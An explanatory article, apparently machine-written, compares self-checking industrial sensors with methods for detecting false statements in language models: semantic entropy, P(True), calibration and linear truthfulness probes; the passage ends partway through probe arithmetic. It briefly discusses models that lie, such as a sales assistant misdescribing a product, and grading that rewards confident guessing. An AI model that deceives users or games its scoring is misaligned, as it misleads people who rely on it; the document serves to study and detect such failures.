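# Reading a Language Model's Internal States to Detect Its False Claims

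## How instruments check themselves, and what there is to read inside a language model

Large language models are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time. They sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, assured style as true ones, so the wording does little to help readers tell them apart. A model also computes many numbers that don't appear in its output, and researchers have searched these for signs that a statement is false. If the signs are dependable, a program could read them and attach a warning to the answer. Engineers have worked on a version of this problem in industrial sensors since the 1980s, and partly solved it by building sensors that monitor their own internal signals.

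### Sensors that report on their own condition

A research group at the University of Oxford tested a mass flow meter on a rig while the true flow stayed at about 2.5 kilograms per second. Ten seconds into the trial, the reported flow began to rise, and it settled 6 or 7% too high. The meter uses the fluid's temperature to calculate flow, and it had lost the signal from its built-in thermometer. Someone watching only the reported flow could not have detected the fault, because a real increase would have produced the same curve.

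Such a fault is even harder to notice under automatic control. In a second trial, a controller adjusted a valve to keep the reported flow at a fixed target. The same fault pushed the reading up, and the controller closed the valve until the reading came back down. After half a minute everything looked normal, but the true flow was about 6% too low. A disturbance in the fluid or a faulty valve could have left the same trace.

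A meter's output is not very useful for detecting faults, because its designers try to make it respond only to the flow. The device's internal signals are more useful. The Oxford group had one test signal that hardly changed with the flow but shifted sharply at low levels of a particular fault, when the reported flow barely changed. The missing thermometer was even easier to detect, because its signal fell faster than a working thermometer's could, then stuck at a value typical of a lost connection.

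From such signals the group designed what it called a self-validating sensor. Henry and Duta (2004), in *Advances in Self-Validating Instrumentation*, describe three outputs that accompany every measurement:

- **A best estimate.** In normal running this is the ordinary reading. After a fault it is a corrected value.
- **An uncertainty.** If the estimate is 4.31 litres per second and the uncertainty is 0.05, the true flow should lie between 4.26 and 4.36 with 95% confidence.
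- **A status flag.** CLEAR means that the sensor calculated the value in the normal way. BLURRED means that live data still arrive but the sensor has corrected them for a fault. BLIND means that the live data no longer follow the quantity, probably for good, so the sensor projects a value from past readings and widens the uncertainty as time passes.

The uncertainty matters even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) state their field's rule that a measurement without an uncertainty is incomplete. The flag indicates how the sensor arrived at the number, which a range of error cannot express.

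Henry and Duta's main example is a flow meter whose liquid contains air bubbles, which make many meters of this type stop working. The bubbles caused an error of about 20% in the raw reading. The self-validating version detected the problem, set the flag to BLURRED, corrected the flow reading and raised the stated uncertainty from roughly 0.2% to 2%. The corrected value stayed close to an independent estimate of the true flow, which is the evidence that the correction was good.

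Manufacturers can build such diagnostics because they can induce each known fault on a test rig, destroying some sensors if necessary, and record the internal signals. Henry and Duta concede that no sensor can detect all of its own possible faults. To catch the rest, they propose comparing several sensors that measure the same quantity and giving less weight to any whose reading differs from the majority.

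### A thermometer with a reference inside it

A thermocouple is a thermometer made of two wires of different metals, joined at one end, which produce a small voltage that depends on temperature. Heat, contamination and vibration slowly alter the wires, which changes the relation between voltage and temperature. Pearce, Veltcheva and colleagues (2023), in *Progress towards in-situ traceability and digitalization of temperature measurements*, call this calibration drift "insidious", because nothing reveals it during use.

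The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has developed a thermocouple with a built-in check for drift. Next to the tip is a crucible about 4 millimetres wide that holds a metal ingot. When the furnace heats through the metal's melting point, the melting ingot absorbs the incoming heat, so the temperature at the tip stops rising for a while and the reading plateaus. Gold melts at 1064.18 °C, so with a gold ingot the plateau should appear at that temperature. If it appears at 1067 °C, the thermocouple is reading almost three degrees high at that point, and the operator can correct for it. NPL's *Self-validating thermocouples* recommends the method for places where it is hard to remove the thermocouple for calibration.

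Contamination could make the ingot drift too, but Pearce and colleagues put the effect at about 0.001 °C for each part per million of impurity, and they had found no measurable drift in industrial use. The rest of the device is less robust. Tucker, Andreu and colleagues (2018), in *Integrated self-validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 °C*, report that one unit stayed within 2.5 °C of its first reading over almost 9,500 hours in service, but also that some crucibles cracked and one leaked its copper.

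Their trial in a gas-fired furnace shows a different weakness. The burners kept switching on and off, which hid several of the plateaus, and over about seven months the team reliably recorded only two. Those two differed by up to 3.4 °C. Back in the laboratory, the team found that the thermocouple had changed by only about a hundredth of a degree. The check had indicated a drift that was not there, probably in part because the furnace heated the device differently on the two occasions.

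Still, the ingot makes this diagnostic stronger than most internal signals. Gold melts at the same temperature whatever the condition of the wires, so the plateau lets us compare the reading with a value that doesn't depend on the thermocouple. A value known independently of the instrument is called a reference standard. The flow meter has no ingot, but engineers had already used reference standards when they compared faulty meters with flows they knew by other means. Without such a comparison at some point, an odd internal signal shows only that something inside the device has changed, not whether the reading is wrong or by how much.

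Physicists rely on the same principle when they decide whether to believe an experiment. The encyclopedia entry *Experiment in Physics* (1998, revised 2023) lists strategies for this drawn up by the physicist and historian of science Allan Franklin. The first is calibration on known phenomena. Before trusting a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, experimenters check that it reproduces the Balmer series, the well-established spectral lines of hydrogen. If it fails, its other results are suspect. Experimenters can also look for an artefact they know must be present, such as the spectrum of the solvent around a sample, or rule out other explanations one by one. The philosopher Ian Hacking had earlier stressed two further grounds for belief: agreement between instruments that work on different principles, and a predicted response when the experimenter disturbs the object. A self-diagnostic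 gives one more reason for confidence, but it is subject to the entry's caveat that no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result. Calibration also applies to the diagnostic itself, which is more trustworthy if it gives the right verdict on cases where the truth is already known.

### From a question to an answer inside a language model

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how these lists pass through a stack of layers that all work in much the same way.

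Each layer makes two additions to the list at every token. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "capital" in a longer text can come to reflect which country the text is about. The feed-forward step works on each token's list separately. It contains many units that respond to particular patterns, and each unit that responds adds its own stored list of numbers to the total, which is why some researchers compare this step to looking something up in a memory. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole operation as a sum:

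hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state, also called the activation, is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. That model produces 131,072 numbers for one token and more than 1.5 million for a twelve-token question. The hidden states at the last token are especially interesting because attention lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the entire question.

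After the final layer, the model rescales the last token's hidden state and multiplies it by a large table of learned numbers, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If only three tokens have scores high enough to matter, with 5 for "Canberra", 4 for "Sydney" and 3 for "Melbourne", their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A token that scores one point higher than another is e times as probable.

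The program now picks a token. It may always take the most probable one or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the answer is complete.

With a random draw, the model in this example would answer "Sydney" about one time in four. The reader would see the same wrong answer from a model that had given "Sydney" a probability of 99%. Like the operator with one line on a chart, the reader sees neither the final probabilities, which show how widely the model's options were spread, nor the hidden states that led to them. Researchers examine these hidden states with probes, small classifiers that use them to score a statement as true or false.

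Neither kind of evidence measures truth directly. The 67% for "Canberra" is a probability that this token comes next, which the model learned to estimate by predicting text. Where the training text is mostly right, a likely continuation tends to be true, but the link is loose enough to allow a lot of error.

### Confabulations and lies

That room for error leads to confabulation. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word for false or erroneous content that a system presents with confidence. It attributes confabulation to next-token prediction, which can produce either accurate or inaccurate text. NIST also uses the term for a few other failures, such as contradicting an earlier statement in the same conversation. Most people say "hallucination" instead, but some of NIST's commenters objected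 that this term treats a program like a person.

"Confabulation" is also borrowed from medicine, where clinicians use it for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive anyone. Healthy people can do something similar. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) draws on a procedure called provoked confabulation, in which a person answers a question without knowing the answer. One such answer gave made-up rules for an American retirement account (a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from age 65) in exactly the vocabulary of a correct answer.

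In a language model, a confabulation is a false statement that the model presents as fact without any aim to deceive. Research on "hallucination" often covers more than this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the papers on text with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many studies mix such errors with hedged answers like "I am not sure, but maybe", which warn the reader. Of 24 first authors whom the team surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two, and 4 said their own work had done so. A detector tested on the mixture may owe part of its success to answers that already express doubt in words.

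Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for a narrower class of errors. They rephrase the question and vary the instructions and the settings for choosing tokens, and they call an error a confabulation only if the model stays confidently wrong every time. If some version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. The distinction is real, because in a semantic illusion the right answer was available to the model all along. But it also depends on how many versions the experimenter tries, since another rephrasing might still produce the right answer. A reader who has only one answer hasn't run this test, so the wider definition is more practical for them.

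*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as knowingly generating a falsehood to reach some other goal, as when a model acting as a salesperson misdescribes a product. To lie, a model must represent the true answer somewhere internally while giving a false one, so a detector can look for that mismatch. A confabulation may involve no such mismatch. If the model never learned the capital of some small territory, its hidden states don't contain the correct answer, and a detector might at best find signs that the model doesn't know it.

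### Scoring a detector

A detector of false statements usually gives each statement a score, which is higher for more suspect statements. Researchers test the detector on statements they already know to be true or false. For example, four false statements might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five true ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a statement as false. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four false statements, a true-positive rate of 75%. ("Positive" here means a false statement, since that is what the detector is looking for.) It also flags one of the five true statements, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold can catch more false statements, but it can also flag more true ones. At 0.25, the detector catches all four false statements but flags three of the true ones, which raises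 the false-positive rate to 60%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance over all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen false statement scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The false statements at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five true ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The false statement therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

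AUROC measures only the order of a detector's scores, so even a good AUROC doesn't supply a threshold, and a score of 0.6 need not mean a 60% chance of falsehood. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ substantially at the low false-positive rates that a busy user would insist on. AUROC describes performance only on the statements tested, and a detector may behave differently under other conditions, just as a thermocouple checked at the melting point of gold may behave differently at other temperatures.

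### Matching the parts

The parts of a self-checking sensor have rough counterparts in a language model, some closer than others.

| Self-checking sensor | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Where the match is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The answer, as a string of chosen tokens | A reading gives one quantity; an answer can contain several claims, some true and some false |
| Internal signals | Hidden states | Engineers know what most signals in a meter measure; training produces hidden states, and researchers must work out their meaning afterwards |
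| Stated uncertainty | Spread of the next-token probabilities | The spread concerns the choice of words; a confident choice can still be false |
| Status flag | A probe's score with a threshold | The flag reflects a diagnosed fault; a probe's score may rise for reasons unrelated to truth |
| Corrected best estimate | No direct counterpart | A warning that an answer is false does not supply the true one |
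| Reference standard, such as the ingot | Statements that people have already labelled true or false | The ingot sits inside the thermocouple and works during use; the labels lie outside the model and do not cover a new claim |

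## Uncertainty signals in the token probabilities

Next-token probabilities are the easiest internal signal to collect, because a model already computes them to generate text. If they are spread over many options, the answer could easily have been different, which seems a good reason to trust it less. It is hard to combine thousands of token probabilities into one number that measures uncertainty about the facts rather than the phrasing.

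### From single tokens to a whole answer

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log-probability of an answer = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02. Scores closer to zero mean more probable answers. Long answers do badly on this measure, since each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Twelve tokens at 0.9 each score −1.26, which is worse than the short answer, even though none of them fell below 90%. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

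length-normalized log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The short answer now scores −0.34 and the long one −0.11, so their order reverses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out that this division assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. The method has had some success in practice, but they see little theoretical justification for it.

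Both scores use only the tokens that the model chose. The entropy of the next-token distribution takes in all the options at one step, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on:

entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

For three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This is close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when all three options are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.15, and it would be zero if one option were certain.

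Entropy and log-probability can indicate different levels of uncertainty. If random sampling picks the 1% option, the entropy at that step is still 0.15, but the chosen token has a log-probability of −4.6. A program that monitored only entropy would miss the unlikely choice.

### Why wording gets in the way

Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France but may begin its answer with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". The entropy at the first token is high, although every option leads to the same fact. Farquhar and colleagues found a real case when they asked a model which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. The answers all named the industrial sector, but their wording varied, so entropy computed over exact sentences wrongly marked them as suspect.

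The wording of an answer can also hide a model's doubt. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly gave the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes gave G12D, which is wrong by one letter. If a sentence has nineteen tokens with probability 0.99 and one decisive token with probability 0.5, its length-normalized score is −0.04. That score suggests more confidence than the score of the twelve-token answer above, although the model gave the fact itself only even odds.

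### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the spread of meanings. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps.

A program asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, and the model samples its tokens at random each time. The program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. A second language model judges entailment, and it is shown the question because a one-word answer such as "Paris" makes no claim on its own. The program then computes the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens or sentences.

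For example, ten answers about the capital of Australia might include six that name Canberra, three that name Sydney and one that names Melbourne. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. Ten answers about the capital of France that all name Paris form one group, with a semantic entropy of zero. If every answer is worded differently, the entropy over exact sentences is 2.30 nats for both countries' answers, so it doesn't distinguish the two sets.

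This example uses the "discrete" version of the method, which counts the answers in each group and needs only their text. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. The two perform about equally well.

The grouping depends on how small a difference in meaning should count. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the program put the answers in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, and so it flagged a correct answer as possibly false.

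Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from three families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real web searches and simple mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors with them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of length-normalized sentence probabilities.

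Long texts need an extra stage, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. The team split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. This method also detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

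Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly than it is defined here, for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to sample the answer. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist. The test that produced the 0.790 result counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method was never meant to catch, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

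### What later studies found

Results since then have varied with the model. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured semantic entropy on trivia questions with four small models and found AUROCs from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B.

They also tested whether the score could keep errors below a chosen limit. They set a threshold on one batch of questions, let the system answer new questions only when its score fell below that threshold, and counted the errors. With one model on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused almost everything. This problem wasn't apparent from the scores' respectable AUROC. It arose because some false answers were among the most confident ones, so a stricter threshold would reject most other answers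 before it rejected those.

Ten samples will also miss a meaning with a probability of 5% about 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the discrete version, at usual sample sizes, tends to understate the entropy relative to an estimate from 100 samples.

Others have tried to improve the method by rephrasing the question as well as sampling several answers. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) reports an AUROC of up to 0.887 with this approach, about 4% above the best competing method. Most of the gain came from grouping the answers more carefully, and rephrasing contributed only modestly.

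The computation required is another obstacle to using semantic entropy. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) explains that token-level measures need only the run that produced the answer, while semantic entropy needs a run for every sample and a second model to compare meanings. Some researchers therefore train probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

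### Asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a more direct measure, P(True). A model answers a question, then is shown the question again with its proposed answer and asked whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "A". This is still a next-token probability, but the token now represents a judgment of the whole answer, so the probability isn't split among the answer's many possible wordings.

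The team tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematical word problems and programming. The largest model's answers that had a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, the P(True) values were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

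Showing the model several of its other answers first also helped. For example, before judging whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States, a model might see a list of answers in which "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The list gives it some of the information that semantic entropy uses. Farquhar and colleagues included a version of this method in their comparison, with up to 20 worked examples, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.698. It did better with larger models, so the gap with semantic entropy might narrow.

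One weakness of P(True) is that the model judges its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as text from the user. On average, P(True) was about 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, a difference that can't be due to the truth of the answers. A simple correction may be to present the answer as the user's before asking for a verdict.

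### Calibration before and after post-training

Probabilities are calibrated when the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. AUROC doesn't test calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Expected calibration error is a common summary of how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap for that band is 0.20.

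Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

Base models tend to be well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found this on many multiple-choice tests with lettered options, and larger models were better calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration considerably worse.

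In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the result to free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations across several model families, base models that answered straight away were nearly always well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

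One proposed explanation for the calibration of base models starts from the training objective, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a class of questions but right only 60% of the time. Making its favoured answers to those questions somewhat less likely would reduce the penalty, and because this change is easy, training should produce it. This works only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The theory therefore predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, since the answer isn't settled at the start. Base models did lose their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned this way. They became underconfident, in that the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

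Post-training usually makes a model's calibration worse, even as it improves accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22 with the post-trained models in their normal chat format. The chat format accounted for less than a fifth of that increase. The increase ranged from mild in the largest Llama model (0.06 to 0.11) to severe in the smallest Gemma model (0.06 to 0.42).

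The method of post-training affects a model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. One version, trained further on example conversations with the same next-token objective, stayed fairly well calibrated. Another, also trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, became significantly miscalibrated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the phrasing of a question than the base model was.

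Some of this damage may be easy to repair. Programs can divide all of a model's token scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2.5, scores of 5, 4 and 3 for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" give about 47%, 32% and 21%, instead of the 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature largely restored calibration on three tests for a model trained with human feedback. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature could not fix. Changing the temperature also doesn't reorder the options, so an answer that the model wrongly ranks first stays first.

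### Why training and grading reward confident guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for false answers that covers both stages of training. For pretraining, they link writing true statements to the seemingly easier task of telling valid statements from errors. To use a base model for this second task, they call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They test it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

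error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. A base model with no other clue can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model sorts the true date as an error. It gets half the mixture wrong, and the formula puts its error rate in writing at no less than 99.7%, which matches the 364 chances in 365 of naming a wrong date.

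Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the main source of errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be a poorly calibrated predictor of text, and pretraining pushes the calibration error, δ, towards zero.

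Errors of this kind should be easy to detect, because a probability distribution spread evenly over 365 dates has an entropy of 5.9 nats, and repeated samples from it would rarely agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

Their argument about post-training is that the usual grading rewards guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

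"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. With a target of 90%, an error loses 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.5, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

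This kind of grading can also erase the uncertainty signal. Suppose the probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% in the Canberra example were perfectly calibrated. A model that drew its answers in those proportions would average about 0.51 points per question, while one that always gave the top answer would average 0.67. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours moving nearly all the probability to the top answer, even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. Kadavath and colleagues describe this shift as a general tendency of reinforcement learning.

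The argument shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how far they have shaped any particular model, and a developer can reward admissions of ignorance in its own training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, which is that training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

### Repeated answers and systematic error

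Metrologists, who study measurement, divide error into precision error, which varies at random from one reading to the next, and bias, which stays the same across readings made under the same conditions. Repeating a measurement shows the size of the precision error, because the readings scatter, but it can't reveal the bias, which shifts them all equally. A flow meter that consistently reads 6% too high may look accurate because its readings agree closely. Estimates of bias have to come from elsewhere, such as past experience or comparison with a reference standard.

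Semantic entropy estimates something like precision error, because it measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had named Canberra every time. Taking more samples wouldn't reveal the error if the model kept giving the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address consistent errors like this, such as misconceptions learned from the training text.

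*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and obtained an AUROC of only 0.58. The settings may partly explain the low score, since the test used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, and lower temperatures make the samples vary less. *HACK* (2025) found more false answers with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Still, a method based on disagreement between samples should do worst on questions chosen for shared misconceptions.

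In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They chose questions the model consistently got right, then placed a distracting introduction before them, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the best threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones, whether certainty was measured by token probabilities or semantic entropy.

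To test whether these confident errors were due to chance, the team compared the errors made under two different introductions. For one Llama model on trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. The same mistakes recurred, as systematic errors would. This comparison does not explain what inside a model makes it so certain of them.

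Rephrasing a question can sometimes expose a language model's error by changing its answer. This would catch many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked, because the model answered the plain question correctly. It fails when the model gives a wrong answer to every phrasing. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two models that were told they could reply "I don't know". The detectors missed about half of the errors that remained confident under every rephrasing, compared with 31% of the cases in which the model expressed doubt under at least one. Individual detectors differed widely.

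## How a truthfulness probe is built and read

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, measures of uncertainty are little help in detecting the error. The model's hidden states may still differ from those that accompany a correct answer, and researchers train truthfulness probes to find the difference. Training a probe doesn't change the language model, but it requires statements already labeled true or false, a record of the hidden states they produce, and a rule for turning a hidden state into a score.

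### Collecting statements and recording hidden states

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found no suitable set of labelled statements, so they made one from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. They used one row of a table to write a true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then replaced its value with one from another row to make a false statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For a sixth topic, general science, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers questioned. The finished set has 6,084 sentences.

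Swapping a single value keeps the true and false versions similar in wording, so a probe can't easily succeed by detecting differences in length or phrasing. Other researchers pair answers instead of statements. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) followed a question about what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds with either "Nothing happens" or "You grow watermelons in your stomach", and compared the hidden states at the last token.

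In both designs the researchers supply the text and the model only reads it. A probe can also be trained on answers that the model wrote, but those answers have to be graded first. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used another language model, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers for one of its four sets of questions.

The choice of false examples affects what a probe detects. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) first compared questions followed by the right answer with the same questions followed by nothing. The difference in hidden states was very consistent, but it mostly reflected the presence of an answer, right or wrong. Gemma-2-2B scored 27.6% on multiple-choice questions when this difference was used to choose its answers, compared with 44.4% when its token probabilities were used. Comparing right answers with wrong ones gave a less consistent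 difference but raised the score to 66.5%.

A program runs each statement through the model and stores the hidden state of one token at one layer. Each hidden state in Azaria and Mitchell's models had 4,096 numbers, so their table had 6,084 rows, one per sentence, and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Layers near the input deal mostly with individual words, and the last layers prepare the choice of the next token, so information about a whole statement should be easiest to find in between. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on five of the 32 layers in the model OPT-6.7b. It classified 71% of statements correctly on average at layer 20, compared with about 65% at layer 16 and 64% at the last layer.

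The best depth varies from model to model. Armstrong and colleagues found it between 56% and 70% of the way through five small models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found the strongest signal at layer 14 in a Llama model, layer 16 in a Mistral model and layer 18 in a Qwen model. Researchers usually choose a layer by setting aside part of the training data, fitting a probe at every layer on the rest, and keeping the layer whose probe does best on the part set aside. Using the final test statements to make this choice would make the result look better than it should.

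Some researchers combine layers instead of choosing one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe on part of the attention output at every layer and averaged the scores, which worked better than using one selected layer. But the gain can be small. When Lee and colleagues averaged the five best layers, their AUROC rose only to 0.954, from 0.952 for the best single layer.

The choice of token depends on where the model has gathered the relevant information. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) located this information by copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. They gave the model "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", preceded by two worked examples, and recorded how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE" as the next word. They then ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved all the hidden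 states. They repeated the Chicago run many times, replacing a single hidden state in each run with its counterpart from the Toronto run.

Three groups of replacements pushed the model towards "TRUE". One was at the name of the city, where the hidden states presumably represent Chicago or Toronto. Another was at the end of the text, in late layers that already encode the model's answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark inferred that these hidden states represent whether the whole statement is true. They trained their probes at the full stop because hidden states at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

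When a probe judges answers to questions, the main choice is whether to read the hidden state at the last token of the question or the last token of the answer. Reading at the end of the question lets a program flag a likely error before the model has written anything. But that hidden state is computed before the answer is sampled, so the probe can estimate only how likely the model is to get the question wrong. If the model could answer either "Canberra" or "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, both answers get the same score.

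### The arithmetic of a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Logistic regression, the most common method of finding the weights, converts z into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

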